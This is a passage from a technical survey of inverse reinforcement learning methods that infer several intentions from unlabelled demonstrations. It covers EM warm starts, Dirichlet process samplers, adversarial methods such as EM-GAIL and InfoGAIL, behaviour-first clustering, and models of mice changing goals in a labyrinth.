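The second test used a simulated highway with three lanes and an off-road strip on either side. One person drove in four styles, either avoiding or seeking collisions and either avoiding or tolerating the off-road strips. EM grouped these drives with K = 6. The program was then given part of a new drive, in the style that avoids collisions but tolerates going off-road, and its own driving was scored by that style's reward. It acted on a mixture of the fitted rewards, weighted by how likely each was to have produced the new drive. This scored higher than learning from the new drive alone or from the new drive pooled with all the old ones. The results cover only one of the four styles, and the person was acting them out, so real drivers may be harder to separate.

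### Poor starting points

EM converges to a nearby optimum, which may be a bad one. In the extreme case, all K rewards start out identical. Every responsibility then equals the intention's share, so EM refits every reward to the whole data set in the same way and ends with K copies of the single pooled reward. Random starting weights avoid this case but can still lead to groups that mix intentions.

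Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021), in *LiMIIRL*, propose a warm start for EM. They compute the discounted feature totals of each demonstration and sort the demonstrations into K clusters with k-means, which assigns each point to the nearest cluster centre. They then get a starting reward for each cluster, either by fitting a reward to its demonstrations or by using the demonstrations' average feature totals as the reward weights. EM then runs as usual.

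They tested this on 100 random gridworlds with three kinds of terrain, such as water, dirt and grass. Each agent preferred one kind and received a penalty ten times as large on the other two. For each world, they used 100 demonstrations for fitting and 100 for testing.

| Starting point | Rounds of EM | Negative log-likelihood | Grouping error | Loss in return |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random weights | 17.2 | 20.05 | 0.13 | 6.75 |
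| Average features of each cluster | 5.1 | 19.76 | 0.04 | 4.49 |
| Reward fitted to each cluster | 3.4 | 19.65 | 0.03 | 3.70 |
| True labels supplied, no EM | none | 19.65 | 0.04 | 3.65 |

The grouping error is 0 when the learned groups match the true groups exactly and close to 1 when the grouping is random. The loss in return is an expected value difference, computed after pairing learned rewards with true ones. Random starts lost almost twice as much return as the better warm start, but their likelihood was nearly the same, well within the margin of error. These results suggest that the usual remedy for local optima, restarting several times and keeping the solution with the highest likelihood, may not find the right groups.

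**When the warm start works.** φ(τ) denotes the feature totals of demonstration τ. Snoswell and colleagues require φ(τ) to have a larger inner product with the totals of a typical demonstration of the same intention than with those of any other intention, by a margin of at least d. For example, the totals (4, 1) have an inner product of 17 with themselves and 8 with (1, 4), a margin of 9. Typical demonstrations of the same intention must also lie close together relative to d. A minority may be atypical, and the clustering may misplace a share δ of the demonstrations.

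Under these conditions, and for a model that assigns probabilities to whole paths, the first round of EM changes the responsibilities of each demonstration by a total of at most

ε = 2δ + (1 − δ) × 2(K − 1) / (β + K − 1)

on average, where β (unrelated to the β above) grows exponentially with the margin. With three intentions, 5 percent misplaced and β = 98, ε is 0.14 out of a possible 2. So the theorem guarantees that EM starts close to a resting point. It doesn't guarantee that this resting point is the right one, beyond what the conditions already assume about the clustering.

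In the gridworlds, the warm start kept its advantage when random moves blurred the clusters and when some intentions were much rarer than others. Snoswell and colleagues also applied it to taxi trips in Porto, on a road network with 292,604 segments. Starting from rewards fitted to each cluster cut the average running time from 198 to 68 minutes, with about the same likelihood. Starting from average features took 243 minutes, which they attributed to poorly separated clusters. Rewards that favour higher speed limits received 85 to 90 percent of the weight. The drivers' true intentions are unknown, so this test shows that the method is fast on real data, but not that the groups are correct.

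Clustering by feature totals can also separate demonstrations that share an intention, such as those of the walkers who reach the top middle square from opposite corners. Mone and Oliehoek, who group by behaviour alone, found a similar split with a simulated arm that reached for six targets. Their method produced twelve clusters, one with the elbow up and one with the elbow down for each target. The split helps someone who wants to choose the posture, but the reward learned from each cluster also penalised the other posture, although the true reward ignored posture. On a scale where 0 is a perfect match, these rewards were 0.71 away from the true one, and combining them by taking the maximum reduced the distance to 0.54.

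### Grouping without a model of the environment

Solving the decision problem in each M step requires known transition probabilities and a manageable number of states, as it does with a single reward. The study that sorted students into subtypes used 17 discrete features, and *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* notes that such methods do not extend to large continuous state spaces.

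In *Truly Batch Model-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning about Multiple Intentions*, Ramponi, Likmeta and colleagues (2020) avoid solving the decision problem. They use the fact that a small change to the best policy cannot improve it. Suppose a driver's policy has one adjustable parameter, and a slight increase would raise the expected speed total by 2 units and lower the expected safety total by 1. If the policy is already the best, the weights on speed and safety must satisfy 2w_speed − w_safety = 0. If the weights also add up to 1, they are 1/3 for speed and 2/3 for safety.

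In general, let M be the matrix of derivatives of the expected feature totals with respect to the policy's parameters. The condition is Mw = 0. Ramponi and colleagues first fit a policy to each person's recorded actions, and then estimate M from the same recordings. Because the estimate M̂ is noisy, usually no weights satisfy the condition exactly, so they minimise

(M̂w)ᵀ [Cov(M̂w)]⁻¹ (M̂w)

over nonnegative weights that sum to 1. This measures the remaining gradient relative to its uncertainty, so directions that the data determine well count for more. Treating the estimation errors as normally distributed turns the same quantity into a likelihood, which takes the place of the product of action probabilities in EM.

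On a continuous version of the puddle grid, this method grouped the agents more accurately than EM with maximum likelihood inverse reinforcement learning. With 100 demonstrations per agent, it took 1.5 seconds, while the EM method took 93 seconds. The comparison somewhat favours this method, since the EM method had to use discretised actions.

The method has two limitations. A zero gradient is necessary for the best policy but not sufficient, because the gradient is also zero where the return is at its lowest. The method also needs several demonstrations from each person to estimate the uncertainty, so the analyst has to know who produced each one. Snoswell and colleagues therefore describe it as solving a partly labelled problem. Because it groups people rather than individual demonstrations, it would blend the calm and hurried drives of someone who does both.

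Ramponi and colleagues also applied it to 14 Twitter accounts, with K = 3. One group of four put 78 percent of its weight on the popularity of the posts it shared, and consisted of a bot, a company and two human resources managers. This is encouraging because the method had no information about who owned the accounts. But the sample was small, and the researchers had to guess which posts each user had seen. They assumed a user had a 1 percent chance of seeing each post from an account they followed.

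### Demonstrations that share part of the way

Drivers headed for one of three destinations may all take the same road before their routes divide. EM over whole demonstrations handles this easily because the shared road has about the same probability under every intention. That probability cancels, like the third step in the example, so the responsibility depends on which exit the driver takes.

The problem arises in adversarial methods, which train a policy against a classifier. *Model-free inverse reinforcement learning with multi-intention, unlabeled, and overlapping demonstrations* (Bighashdel, Jancura and Dubbelman, 2022) examines two of these, InfoGAIL and IntentionGAIL. Both reward a step for resembling the demonstrations and add λ log P(k | s, a), where P(k | s, a) is the probability of intention k given only that step. This term keeps the policies for different intentions distinct.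 After the exit it is zero, because the intention is obvious. On the shared road each intention has probability 1/3, so the term is −1.10λ even if the imitation is perfect. In general, a step that m intentions share loses λ log m.

Their alternative, EM-GAIL, gives each intention its own classifier. Each round has four steps:

1. Run the current policy for each intention, and train a network to tell from a single step which policy produced it.
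2. Apply this network to the demonstrated steps to get their responsibilities.
3. For each intention, train the classifier to tell the weighted demonstrated steps from the policy's own.
4. Improve each policy so that its classifier finds the two harder to tell apart.

They prove that the penalty on shared steps disappears when training reaches its optimum. In simulations where they gave the methods the number of intentions, EM-GAIL's advantage over the older approach grew as the demonstrations overlapped more. With two intentions for a hopping robot, both methods labelled about 99 percent of the demonstrated steps correctly. With four targets for a robot arm, EM-GAIL labelled 96.8 percent correctly and the older approach 52.4 percent.

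EM-GAIL assigns responsibilities to single steps. For steps on the shared road, it gives each destination a responsibility of one third, even if the driver later takes the first exit, which identifies the destination. The *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* also applies EM to single steps, because it allows the intention to change during a demonstration.

A more serious limitation is that, at the optimum the proof assumes, EM-GAIL's final reward carries no information about what the demonstrators wanted, even if its groups and policies are right. Every classifier outputs ½ there, so every imitated step earns the same reward, log 2. An analyst who needs rewards for a new environment could fit a separate reward to each of EM-GAIL's groups, for example with Fu and colleagues' state-only version of the adversarial method.

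### Separate rewards with a shared prior

An analyst could avoid grouping by fitting a separate reward to each demonstration, but this wastes data. With fifty drives per intention and identifiable weights, a reward fitted to one drive would have roughly fifty times the squared error of a reward fitted to the group. Ramponi and colleagues saw this effect in the puddle grid, where two agents both avoided the puddles, but one always started by going up and the other by going down. The first agent's recordings gave the right weights only when combined with the second's.

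*Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning* (Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf, 2011) assumes that each demonstration has its own reward function, drawn from an unknown distribution shared by all the demonstrations. The method learns from the whole data set which rewards are common, and uses this distribution as a prior to help infer the reward when a demonstration is too short to determine it.

Suppose drivers' weights on speed follow a normal distribution with mean 2 and variance 1, and one driver's short drive gives an estimate of 4 with an error variance of 3. The best estimate for that driver is (1 × 4 + 3 × 2) / 4 = 2.5. If a longer drive gave the same estimate with an error variance of 0.1, the best estimate would be 3.8.

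Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf offer two versions. In one, the demonstrator chooses actions by a softmax rule whose consistency varies between demonstrations. The other replaces this rule with a prior on how far the demonstrator's return falls short of the best possible. A prior that gives some probability to every shortfall can make the true reward less likely but cannot exclude it, whereas the firm bounds behind Kim and colleagues' feasible sets can.

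In tests on randomly generated decision problems, where each 50-step demonstration had a different reward, the softmax version lost less return than a model that assumed one common reward. Its advantage grew with the number of demonstrations. The simulated rewards came from the same kind of distribution that the method assumes, which is the most favourable case.

A shared prior suits people who differ by degrees, but it works badly if they fall into distinct groups and the prior has a single peak. In the earlier motorway example, three in ten drivers had a weight of 6 and the rest had a weight of −1, so the mean is 1.1 and the variance is 10.3. If the estimate from a short drive is correctly 6 but has an error variance of 10.3, a normal prior with that mean and variance pulls the estimate down to 3.55, a weight that no driver has. EM with K = 2 would instead estimate which of the two groups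 the drive belongs to. Dirichlet process methods put a prior on the groups, so the analyst does not have to supply K.

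## Grouping demonstrations when the number of intentions is unknown

An analyst who does not know K can infer it along with the rewards. This requires a prior over all possible groupings, from a single group to a separate group for every demonstration. Choi and Kim's *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions* (2012) uses a Dirichlet process as this prior. Like EM, their method assumes that each demonstration serves one intention and that each intention has a linear reward.

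### A prior over groupings

Take one demonstration out of the data set and leave the other M − 1 in their groups. Before considering any behaviour, the prior puts it back with these probabilities:

P(existing group k) = n_k / (M − 1 + α)

P(new group) = α / (M − 1 + α)

Here n_k is the number of other demonstrations in group k, and α is a positive number that the analyst chooses. If α is 1 and ten other demonstrations form groups of six and four, the eleventh joins the larger group with probability 6/11, joins the smaller one with probability 4/11, and starts a new group with probability 1/11.

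The next step is to multiply each of these by the probability of the demonstration under that group's reward, then rescale the results to sum to 1. Suppose the six drivers in the larger group choose the fast option nine times in ten, the four in the smaller group choose it one time in ten, and the eleventh driver makes ten choices, five of them fast. That sequence has a probability of about 0.000006 under either existing group. If a new group's probability of choosing fast is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1, the sequence has an average probability of 0.00036 under a new group. The driver therefore starts a new group with probability 0.86. If the driver had made only two choices, one fast and one slow, that probability would be 0.16.

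α matters less as demonstrations get longer. Lowering α from 1 to 0.1 reduces the probability from 0.86 to 0.38, but for a driver with ten fast and ten slow choices, the probability stays above 0.98.

In a real decision problem, averaging over all possible rewards would take too long, because each reward requires solving for a policy. Choi and Kim use random sampling instead. Each round has two steps:

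1. For each demonstration, draw a candidate group from the prior probabilities above. If it is a new group, draw its reward from a prior on rewards. Move the demonstration there with probability min(1, P(ξ | candidate reward) / P(ξ | current reward)).
2. For each group, propose new weights r* = r + (τ²/2) ∇ log f(r) + τε, where f(r) is the prior probability of r times the probability of the group's demonstrations, τ sets the step size and ε is random noise. Then accept or reject r*.

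The gradient moves the proposals towards weights that explain the group better, and the noise lets the search leave a poor solution. The acceptance rule in the second step corrects for the difference in probability between a proposal and its reverse. After many rounds, each grouping appears roughly in proportion to its posterior probability. The analyst can then count how often any two demonstrations share a group, without matching labels between samples.

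### Why spare groups helped the older method

Choi and Kim first tested three simulated agents with different random rewards on an eight-by-eight grid. With few demonstrations per agent, neither the Dirichlet process nor EM grouped them well, and both lost about as much return as fitting a reward to each demonstration separately. With more demonstrations, both improved on separate fitting, and the Dirichlet process beat EM whether EM was given 3, 6 or 9 groups. The Dirichlet process also ran much faster because it takes one gradient step per group in each round, while each M step of EM fits every reward from start to finish.

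The second test used three drivers on a three-lane highway. Two liked to drive fast and avoid collisions, one in the left lane and the other in the right. The third drove more slowly and tried to hit other cars. Each driver contributed three drives of 40 steps, and the results are averages over ten data sets.

| Method | Groups in use at the end | Expected value difference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Separate reward for each drive | not applicable | 0.52 |
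| EM, 3 groups available | 2.2 | 4.53 |
| EM, 6 groups available | 3.1 | 0.89 |
| Dirichlet process, uniform prior on weights | 3.3 | 0.35 |
| Dirichlet process, normal prior on weights | 3.1 | 0.36 |

EM did worst when given the correct number of groups, much worse than not grouping at all. Choi and Kim attribute this to local optima, and the group counts fit that explanation. With three groups available, EM used only 2.2 on average, so different drivers often shared a reward.

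If two of three starting rewards resemble the same driver, the other two drivers have to share the remaining reward. If each starting reward is equally likely to be closest to any of the three drivers, three starting rewards cover all the drivers only 22 percent of the time, while six cover them 74 percent. The spare groups do little harm because EM can leave them empty or turn them into copies of other groups. The 0.89 has a standard error of 0.57, though, so EM with six groups was not clearly worse than the Dirichlet process or separate fitting.

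In a third test, on the game Mario Bros, four players with different styles each contributed three games. EM failed to separate the four players even with eight groups available. It used only three groups, even after 100 restarts, and put most of the enemy killer's games together with those of a player who avoided both enemies and coins. The Dirichlet process used five groups. It placed one of the coin collector's games in the expert's group and split the enemy killer's games between two groups that had the same weight on killing enemies.

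Stopping the sampler too early can also give the wrong number of groups. In *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling*, Katupilla and Lakshminath (2026) reimplemented the method and ran it on 20 demonstrations from two kinds of agent in a small objectworld. After 300 rounds, it found three groups with α set to 1, 3 or 5. After 500 rounds with α = 5, it found the correct two groups with no errors. Getting the same number of groups from several values of α therefore doesn't show that the sampler has run long enough.

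With three kinds of agent, the sampler found the right number of groups but put many demonstrations in the wrong ones. The adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for a perfect grouping and about 0 for a random one, was 0.58. Raising α as high as 15 did not improve it. The grid happened to contain no blue objects, so the agent that liked blue and disliked red could only avoid red, and it often moved like the agent that liked black. On a second grid, which had all three colours, the sampler kept merging the same two agents, and the index was 0.48.

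### Neural rewards for a growing number of intentions

*Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* lists a later method, by Arora and colleagues in 2021, that combines the Dirichlet process with maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning. In the same year, Bighashdel, Meletis and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extended the approach to neural networks. Sampling all the weights of a large network would be slow, so they use the Dirichlet process prior within a version of EM. Their network has a shared base, which turns the features of a state into learned features, and a linear output, or head, for each intention. The algorithm goes through the demonstrations one at a time:

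1. Create a spare head with random weights and solve for its policy.
2. Calculate the responsibility of each head for the demonstration, with n_k as the prior weight of an existing head and α as that of the spare one.
3. Draw one head at random according to these responsibilities and assign the demonstration to it. Keep the spare head only if the draw selects it, and delete any head that has no demonstrations left.
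4. Update the base and the heads, using the difference between demonstrated and predicted visits.

Every demonstration helps to train the base, so a feature that matters to all the intentions, such as the number of blue squares nearby in binaryworld, can be learned from the whole data set. A second variant draws a candidate head from the prior and accepts or rejects it, as in the first step of Choi and Kim's sampler. Each round is quicker, but this variant needs more rounds and was slower overall.

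Bighashdel and colleagues tested both variants on versions of objectworld and binaryworld in which each intention assigns different rewards to the same three situations. In binaryworld, one intention gives +5 when four neighbouring squares have a certain colour, −10 when five do and 0 otherwise, while another gives −10, 0 and +5 in those same cases. Both variants lost much less return than EM or the linear Dirichlet process method, including on new grids.

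They then fixed the number of heads at two or five while varying the true number of intentions from one to six. Having too few or too many heads increased the loss. This seems to conflict with the highway test, where spare groups helped. The difference is probably because these demonstrations had 8 steps instead of 40. A short demonstration contains less evidence about its intention, so demonstrations of one intention are more easily split between their own head and a spare one, which leaves less data for learning each reward.

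### Generative methods with a fixed set of codes

These neural methods still need known transition probabilities. Adversarial methods need only a simulator, but the best-known ones go back to a fixed number of groups. In InfoGAIL, whose penalty on shared steps came up earlier, the policy has an extra input called a code. Li, Song and Ermon (2017), in *InfoGAIL*, draw a code c at the start of each simulated run from a fixed list with fixed probabilities. A second network, Q, guesses the code from the policy's behaviour, and the policy earns a bonus for making the code easy to guess:

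E[log Q(c | τ)] + H(c),

where τ is the simulated path and H(c) is the entropy of the codes. This is a lower bound on the mutual information between code and path, which measures how much one reveals about the other. Without the bonus, the policy could ignore the code.

One test used 80 demonstrations from a driving simulator, each showing a car passing another on the left or on the right. With two codes, the policy learned one manoeuvre for each, and Q labelled 81.9 percent of the demonstrated steps correctly, compared with 55.4 percent for k-means and 90.8 percent for a network trained on the true labels. When the policy was trained the same way without codes, the car passed on the right and then swerved to the left. Li and colleagues attribute this to the classifier, which scores single steps rather than comparing whole manoeuvres.

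Fixed code probabilities make rare intentions hard to separate. Suppose 90 percent of drivers pass on the left, but the two codes are fixed at 50 percent each. If one code always produces left passes, the other must produce them 80 percent of the time to match the data, so neither code represents passing on the right.

In 2023, Fu, Tang and colleagues made these probabilities learnable in *Ess-InfoGAIL* and added labels for 0.5 to 2 percent of the data. They tested this on a simulated arm that reaches for six targets, where the most common target was 100 times as frequent as the rarest. They measured how well the codes matched the targets using normalised mutual information, which is 0 for unrelated groupings and 1 for identical ones. Ess-InfoGAIL scored 0.66 and InfoGAIL 0.30. Most of the gain came from the labels, since a version with only the labels scored 0.61 and one with only the learnable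 probabilities scored 0.31.

Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the analyst still has to set the number of codes and label a few examples of every category. An analyst who can do this already knows the number of intentions. InfoGAIL and Ess-InfoGAIL are also designed to reproduce behaviour, so an analyst who wants reward functions to use elsewhere has to fit those separately.

### Grouping by behaviour before fitting rewards

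Mone and Oliehoek group demonstrations by how the agent moves, then fit a reward to each group with an ordinary single-reward method. A transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, turns each demonstration into a vector. During training, which requires no labels or rewards, it processes each demonstration twice with different units switched off at random, and learns to place the two vectors close together and far from those of other demonstrations. It also learns to place short segments near the demonstration they come from.

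The next step links each demonstration to its nearest neighbours to form a graph. If the graph has disconnected parts, each part is a group. Otherwise, a community-detection algorithm divides the graph, with a resolution setting that controls how fine the division is. The method tries many combinations of resolution and number of neighbours, and keeps the grouping that changes least when these settings change slightly.

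They tested it on five simulated robots, each with three or six goals. For each goal, they trained one policy and recorded 100 demonstrations. They ran Ess-InfoGAIL with 3, 6 and 12 codes to see how the wrong number of codes affects the grouping. The table gives the normalised mutual information between the groups and the true goals.

| Robot | True goals | Ess-InfoGAIL, 3 codes | Ess-InfoGAIL, 6 codes | Ess-InfoGAIL, 12 codes | K-means, true number | Behaviour-first |
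| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reacher | 6 | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.84 |
| Pusher | 6 | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Walker | 3 | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| Hopper | 3 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| HalfCheetah | 3 | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.71 | 1.00 |

Ess-InfoGAIL did best on every robot when the number of codes matched the number of goals. With too few codes, demonstrations of the goals that lack a code get mixed into the other groups. If there are too many, it splits real groups because it has to use the extra codes.

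Pusher and Hopper are easy cases, since k-means sorts them perfectly too. The learned vectors make the most difference on Reacher and Walker. The set-up also favours grouping by behaviour, because one policy produced all the demonstrations for each goal, so those with the same reward mostly looked alike.

Better groups did not always lead to better rewards. On the four robots other than Reacher, Mone and Oliehoek's method learned rewards closer to the true ones than Ess-InfoGAIL did. But k-means with 12 groups, two to four times the true number, did about as well as their method, with no statistically significant difference on any of the four. On Pusher, the distance between learned and true rewards was 0.34 for the behaviour-first groups, 0.37 for 12 k-means groups and 0.43 for three k-means groups. With 100 demonstrations per goal, splitting a goal does little harm, whereas merging two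 goals means one reward has to explain both.

They also tried a nonparametric Bayesian method on these robots. The full version would have needed about 50 hours per round, so they replaced its planning step with simple local controllers. The resulting groups were almost unrelated to the goals. This is weak evidence against Dirichlet processes, because the simplified version could no longer plan ahead, but the 50-hour estimate shows how long planning inside the sampler can take.

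### One goal in two styles, two goals with one behaviour

The main objection to grouping by behaviour is that demonstrators with the same reward can behave differently, as with the elbow-up and elbow-down groups for each target on Reacher. Splitting them is a drawback for recovering rewards, although Mone and Oliehoek count it as an advantage. The separate rewards were at a distance of 0.71 from the true ones, compared with 0.62 for Ess-InfoGAIL with six codes. Combining the two rewards for each target brought them closer to the true ones than Ess-InfoGAIL's, but this requires knowing which groups share a target.

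Splitting demonstrations by a feature that the true reward ignores does not increase their likelihood. Suppose the elbow goes up in half of the demonstrations and the true reward ignores elbow position. A single reward gives either posture a probability of 0.5. With two groups, each posture is nearly certain within its own group, but each group contains only half of the demonstrations, so the probability is again about 0.5. Since the prior favours one group, a likelihood-based method should not make the split.

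This changes if the choice recurs within a demonstration. Suppose each demonstration contains five reaches, with the elbow on the same side throughout. A single reward that ignores posture gives each demonstration's pattern a probability of 0.5^5, or about 0.03, while two groups still give it 0.5. The likelihood then favours two intentions, and a lasting preference for one posture is arguably an intention.

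Both approaches can also make the opposite error of merging two rewards that produce similar behaviour. The likelihood depends only on action probabilities, so it cannot separate rewards that lead to the same probabilities. Katupilla and Lakshminath's sampler had trouble even with rewards whose demonstrations only partly overlapped.

Grouping by likelihood has an advantage when two rewards agree at most steps but differ at a crucial one, such as the exit from a shared road. The exit alone then determines the responsibilities, whereas vectors that summarise the whole drive may barely differ, depending on what the network has learned to represent.

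Grouping by behaviour is still useful because it needs no transition probabilities, and the analyst can inspect the groups and correct mistakes before fitting any reward. The groups can also serve as a starting point for a likelihood method, as clusters of feature totals did for EM. To check whether two groups need separate rewards, the analyst can fit a single reward to both and compare it with a model that has two rewards and the groups' shares, using demonstrations that neither model was fitted to. If the single reward predicts these demonstrations about as well, the analyst should merge the groups.

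### Choosing the settings and checking the number of groups

The easiest way to choose α is by the number of groups it implies. Before any evidence from behaviour, the expected number of groups among M demonstrations is

Σ_i α / (α + i), for i from 0 to M − 1.

For 50 demonstrations, this gives 1.4 groups with α = 0.1, 4.5 with α = 1 and 12.5 with α = 5. In a test with three intentions and 48 demonstrations, Bighashdel and colleagues found that α values between 0.5 and 1 worked best, which imply between 2.9 and 4.5 groups. The number of groups produced increased with α, and the loss in return rose both below and above this range.

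An analyst can therefore start from a plausible number of intentions, find the α that implies it, and repeat the analysis with much larger and much smaller values of α. Each analysis should use long runs from several different starting groupings, given what happened after 300 rounds in objectworld. If the inferred number of intentions still depends on α, there is probably too little data to determine it.

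With EM, the analyst can try several values of K, subtract a penalty from each log-likelihood, and choose the K with the highest result. The Bayesian information criterion, a standard choice, subtracts half the logarithm of the number of demonstrations for each free parameter. With 50 drives and six features, another group adds six weights and one share, so it must raise the log-likelihood by more than ½ × 7 × log 50 = 13.7. This can be too strict if the data leave some of the weights undetermined. Comparing the models on demonstrations not used for fitting avoids counting parameters. Either way, each K needs many restarts, because a bad local optimum may make the right number of groups look wrong, as in the highway test.

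Grouping by behaviour also needs thresholds. Mone and Oliehoek treat a group as noise if it has fewer than five demonstrations or less than 2 percent of the data, so a rare intention can be lost. When new demonstrations arrive, those too far from every existing group become candidates for a new one. They set this distance limit by hand, but suggest using a high percentile of the distances within known groups, such as the 99th. About one in a hundred ordinary demonstrations would then exceed the limit, so a single outlier is not enough reason to add an intention. When they added a third goal to Walker, Hopper and HalfCheetah in this way, the method produced four or five groups instead of three.

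When there are too many groups, some are usually near-copies of others. Two groups may have almost the same policy, or differ only in where their demonstrations start, or one may contain a single demonstration, as happened with the enemy killer. Even a fault in the program can create extra groups. When Katupilla and Lakshminath divided the work among 16 processors, they got 16 to 18 groups from 20 demonstrations by two kinds of agent, because the program treated weights that differed slightly between processors as different rewards. The average error of the weights hardly changed, so it did not reveal the problem.

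When there are too few groups, one demonstrator's repeated choices in the same state are correlated within a group, just as they are in pooled data with several intentions. Another sign that a group should be split is a weight near zero on speed when each driver in the group consistently goes fast or consistently goes slow.

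## Finding changes of intention within a demonstration

When a mouse runs to water and then runs home, its intention changes during the demonstration, so a method must infer an intention for each step. A single step is usually weak evidence, because a thirsty mouse and a tired one may take the same turn at a junction. Most methods therefore also use the surrounding steps, which requires an assumption about how intentions change over time. The methods differ mainly in this assumption.

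Researchers have tested most of the recent methods on the same recordings of ten mice with restricted access to water. The mice moved freely in the dark for seven hours through a labyrinth with 127 nodes. A port at one of the dead ends gave water at most once every 90 seconds. The entrance counts as "home". Nobody knows what the mice wanted at any moment, so these recordings can show whether a method predicts behaviour and finds plausible goals, but not whether it finds the true ones.

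### Grouping steps without regard to their order

Michini and How (2012), in *Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, divide the recorded steps into groups and explain each group with a simple reward, which an analyst can interpret as a subgoal, such as reaching the water port. The method infers the number of subgoals from the data and can handle cyclic tasks, in which the agent ends where it started. Such tasks are difficult to explain with a single reward function over places, because if the entrance were the most rewarding place in the labyrinth, the mouse would have no reason to leave it.

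The method uses a Dirichlet process prior, which depends on the number of steps in each group but not on their order. Suppose a mouse in a corridor moves towards the water with probability 0.9 when it is thirsty and towards home with probability 0.9 when it is tired. If the two groups are equally large, a single step towards home has a 0.9 probability of belonging to the "tired" group, even in the middle of a long run to the water. Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation*, observe that such models often create redundant intentions and switch rapidly between them. A later prior favours staying with the current intention, but they consider its computation too slow even for moderately sized problems.

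*Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Nonparametric Spatio-Temporal Subgoal Modeling* (2018) builds on Michini and How's method and points out that it also does not learn how the subgoals are related, so it gives no policy that would extend the demonstrator's strategy to new situations.

### Weights that drift over time

Ashwood, Jha and Pillow, in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior* (2022), assume that motives change gradually, as thirst and fatigue do. Their method, DIRL, builds the reward from a few goal maps, each of which assigns a number to every place:

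r_t(s) = Σ_k w_kt u_k(s)

Here u_k is goal map k and w_kt is its weight at time t. Each weight equals its previous value plus normally distributed noise, so large jumps are unlikely. The method alternates between fitting the maps and fitting the weights. For two maps and runs of about 20 steps, it estimates 2 × (127 + 20) = 294 numbers, while estimating a separate reward at every step would require 127 × 20 = 2,540.

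The weights depend only on the time since the start of a run, so all the runs must follow roughly the same schedule. Ashwood and colleagues therefore used a clustering algorithm to select 200 similar runs from the recordings. They found a water map and a home map. The port was the most rewarding place at first, and home overtook it after about six seconds. When they allowed a third map, it repeated the water map. In a second group of mice, which were not short of water and had no port, they found a home map and an "explore" map with rewards at many nodes.

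The gradual shift from water to home does not show that any individual mouse changed its goal gradually. If each mouse switched abruptly but at a different time, the weights shared by all the runs would still tend to change smoothly.

*Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (2025) also uses weights that vary over time and extends the approach to continuous movement. It examines the recovered rewards only in discrete environments, because the soft value is intractable in continuous ones.

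### A Markov chain over intentions

In hierarchical inverse Q-learning (HIQL), Zhu and colleagues instead assume that exactly one intention is active at each step and that the next intention depends only on the present one. Let ρ_k be the probability that a demonstration starts with intention k, Λ_jk the probability that intention k follows intention j at the next step, and π_k the policy for intention k.

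HIQL uses EM, but the E step now has to consider every possible sequence of intentions, and a 500-step recording with three intentions has 3^500 of them. The forward-backward algorithm gets the responsibilities without listing these sequences:

1. Go forwards through the demonstration. F_t(k) combines the evidence up to step t with the possibility that intention k is active there. It starts as F_1(k) = ρ_k π_k(a_1 | s_1) and continues as F_t(k) = π_k(a_t | s_t) Σ_j F_t−1(j) Λ_jk.
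2. Go backwards from the last step T. B_t(k) is the probability of the later actions if intention k is active at step t. It starts as B_T(k) = 1 and continues as B_t(k) = Σ_j Λ_kj π_j(a_t+1 | s_t+1) B_t+1(j).
3. Multiply and rescale. The responsibility of intention k for step t is z_t(k) = F_t(k) B_t(k) / Σ_j F_t(j) B_t(j).

The environment's transition probabilities cancel out, as before. Summing F_T(k) over all intentions gives the probability of all the actions in the demonstration, with each action predicted from the current state and the earlier steps.

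Suppose the mouse in the corridor is equally likely to start thirsty or tired, and keeps its intention with probability 0.9 at each step. It takes one step towards the water and then one towards home. Given only these two steps, the responsibility of "tired" for the second step is 0.66. This rises to 0.90 if the third step is towards home, and drops to 0.30 if the third step is towards the water, which makes the second step look like a mistake.

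**The M step** uses these responsibilities to update the parameters. The new ρ_k is the average of z_1(k) over all demonstrations. The new Λ_jk is the expected number of times that k follows j, divided by the expected number of times that anything follows j, including j itself. The probability that intention j at step t is followed by k is proportional to F_t(j) Λ_jk π_k(a_t+1 | s_t+1) B_t+1(k). Finally, each reward r_k maximises

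Σ_t z_t(k) log π_k(a_t | s_t),

summed over all demonstrations. This is the ordinary single-reward problem with a weight on each step. Zhu and colleagues use a solver that gets the reward by least squares. Its model of behaviour differs slightly from the soft-optimal one, because it takes the maximum over actions at the next step instead of the log-sum-exp.

They fitted HIQL to the same 200 runs that Ashwood and colleagues had selected, and two intentions gave the best Bayesian information criterion. They named the one that led straight to the port "thirsty" and the one that led back to the entrance "tired". A switch from thirsty to tired was more likely than the reverse. Averaged over all runs, the probability of "thirsty" fell gradually, although the model allows only abrupt switches. The mice that were not short of water had an "exploring" intention instead of "thirsty", and they usually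 switched from it to "tired" after a step or two.

HIQL predicted held-out runs better than DIRL in both groups of mice. Zhu and colleagues conclude that a step function describes the changes in intention better than a smooth curve. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because the two methods also fit rewards differently. In a simulated gridworld, HIQL beat DIRL even when each had only one intention, so switching could not explain the difference. Zhu and colleagues also used the test data to choose the best of ten random starts, which biases HIQL's scores upwards.

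### Switches that depend on the place

In HIQL, the probability of switching intentions does not depend on the state, so a mouse at the water port is no more likely to lose interest in water than a mouse anywhere else. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Locally Consistent Reward Functions* (Nguyen, Low and Jaillet, 2015) had already proposed a model in which this probability depends on both the current intention and the state. The paper took up a question from the early literature, whether different rewards could explain behaviour in different regions if no single reward explains all of it.

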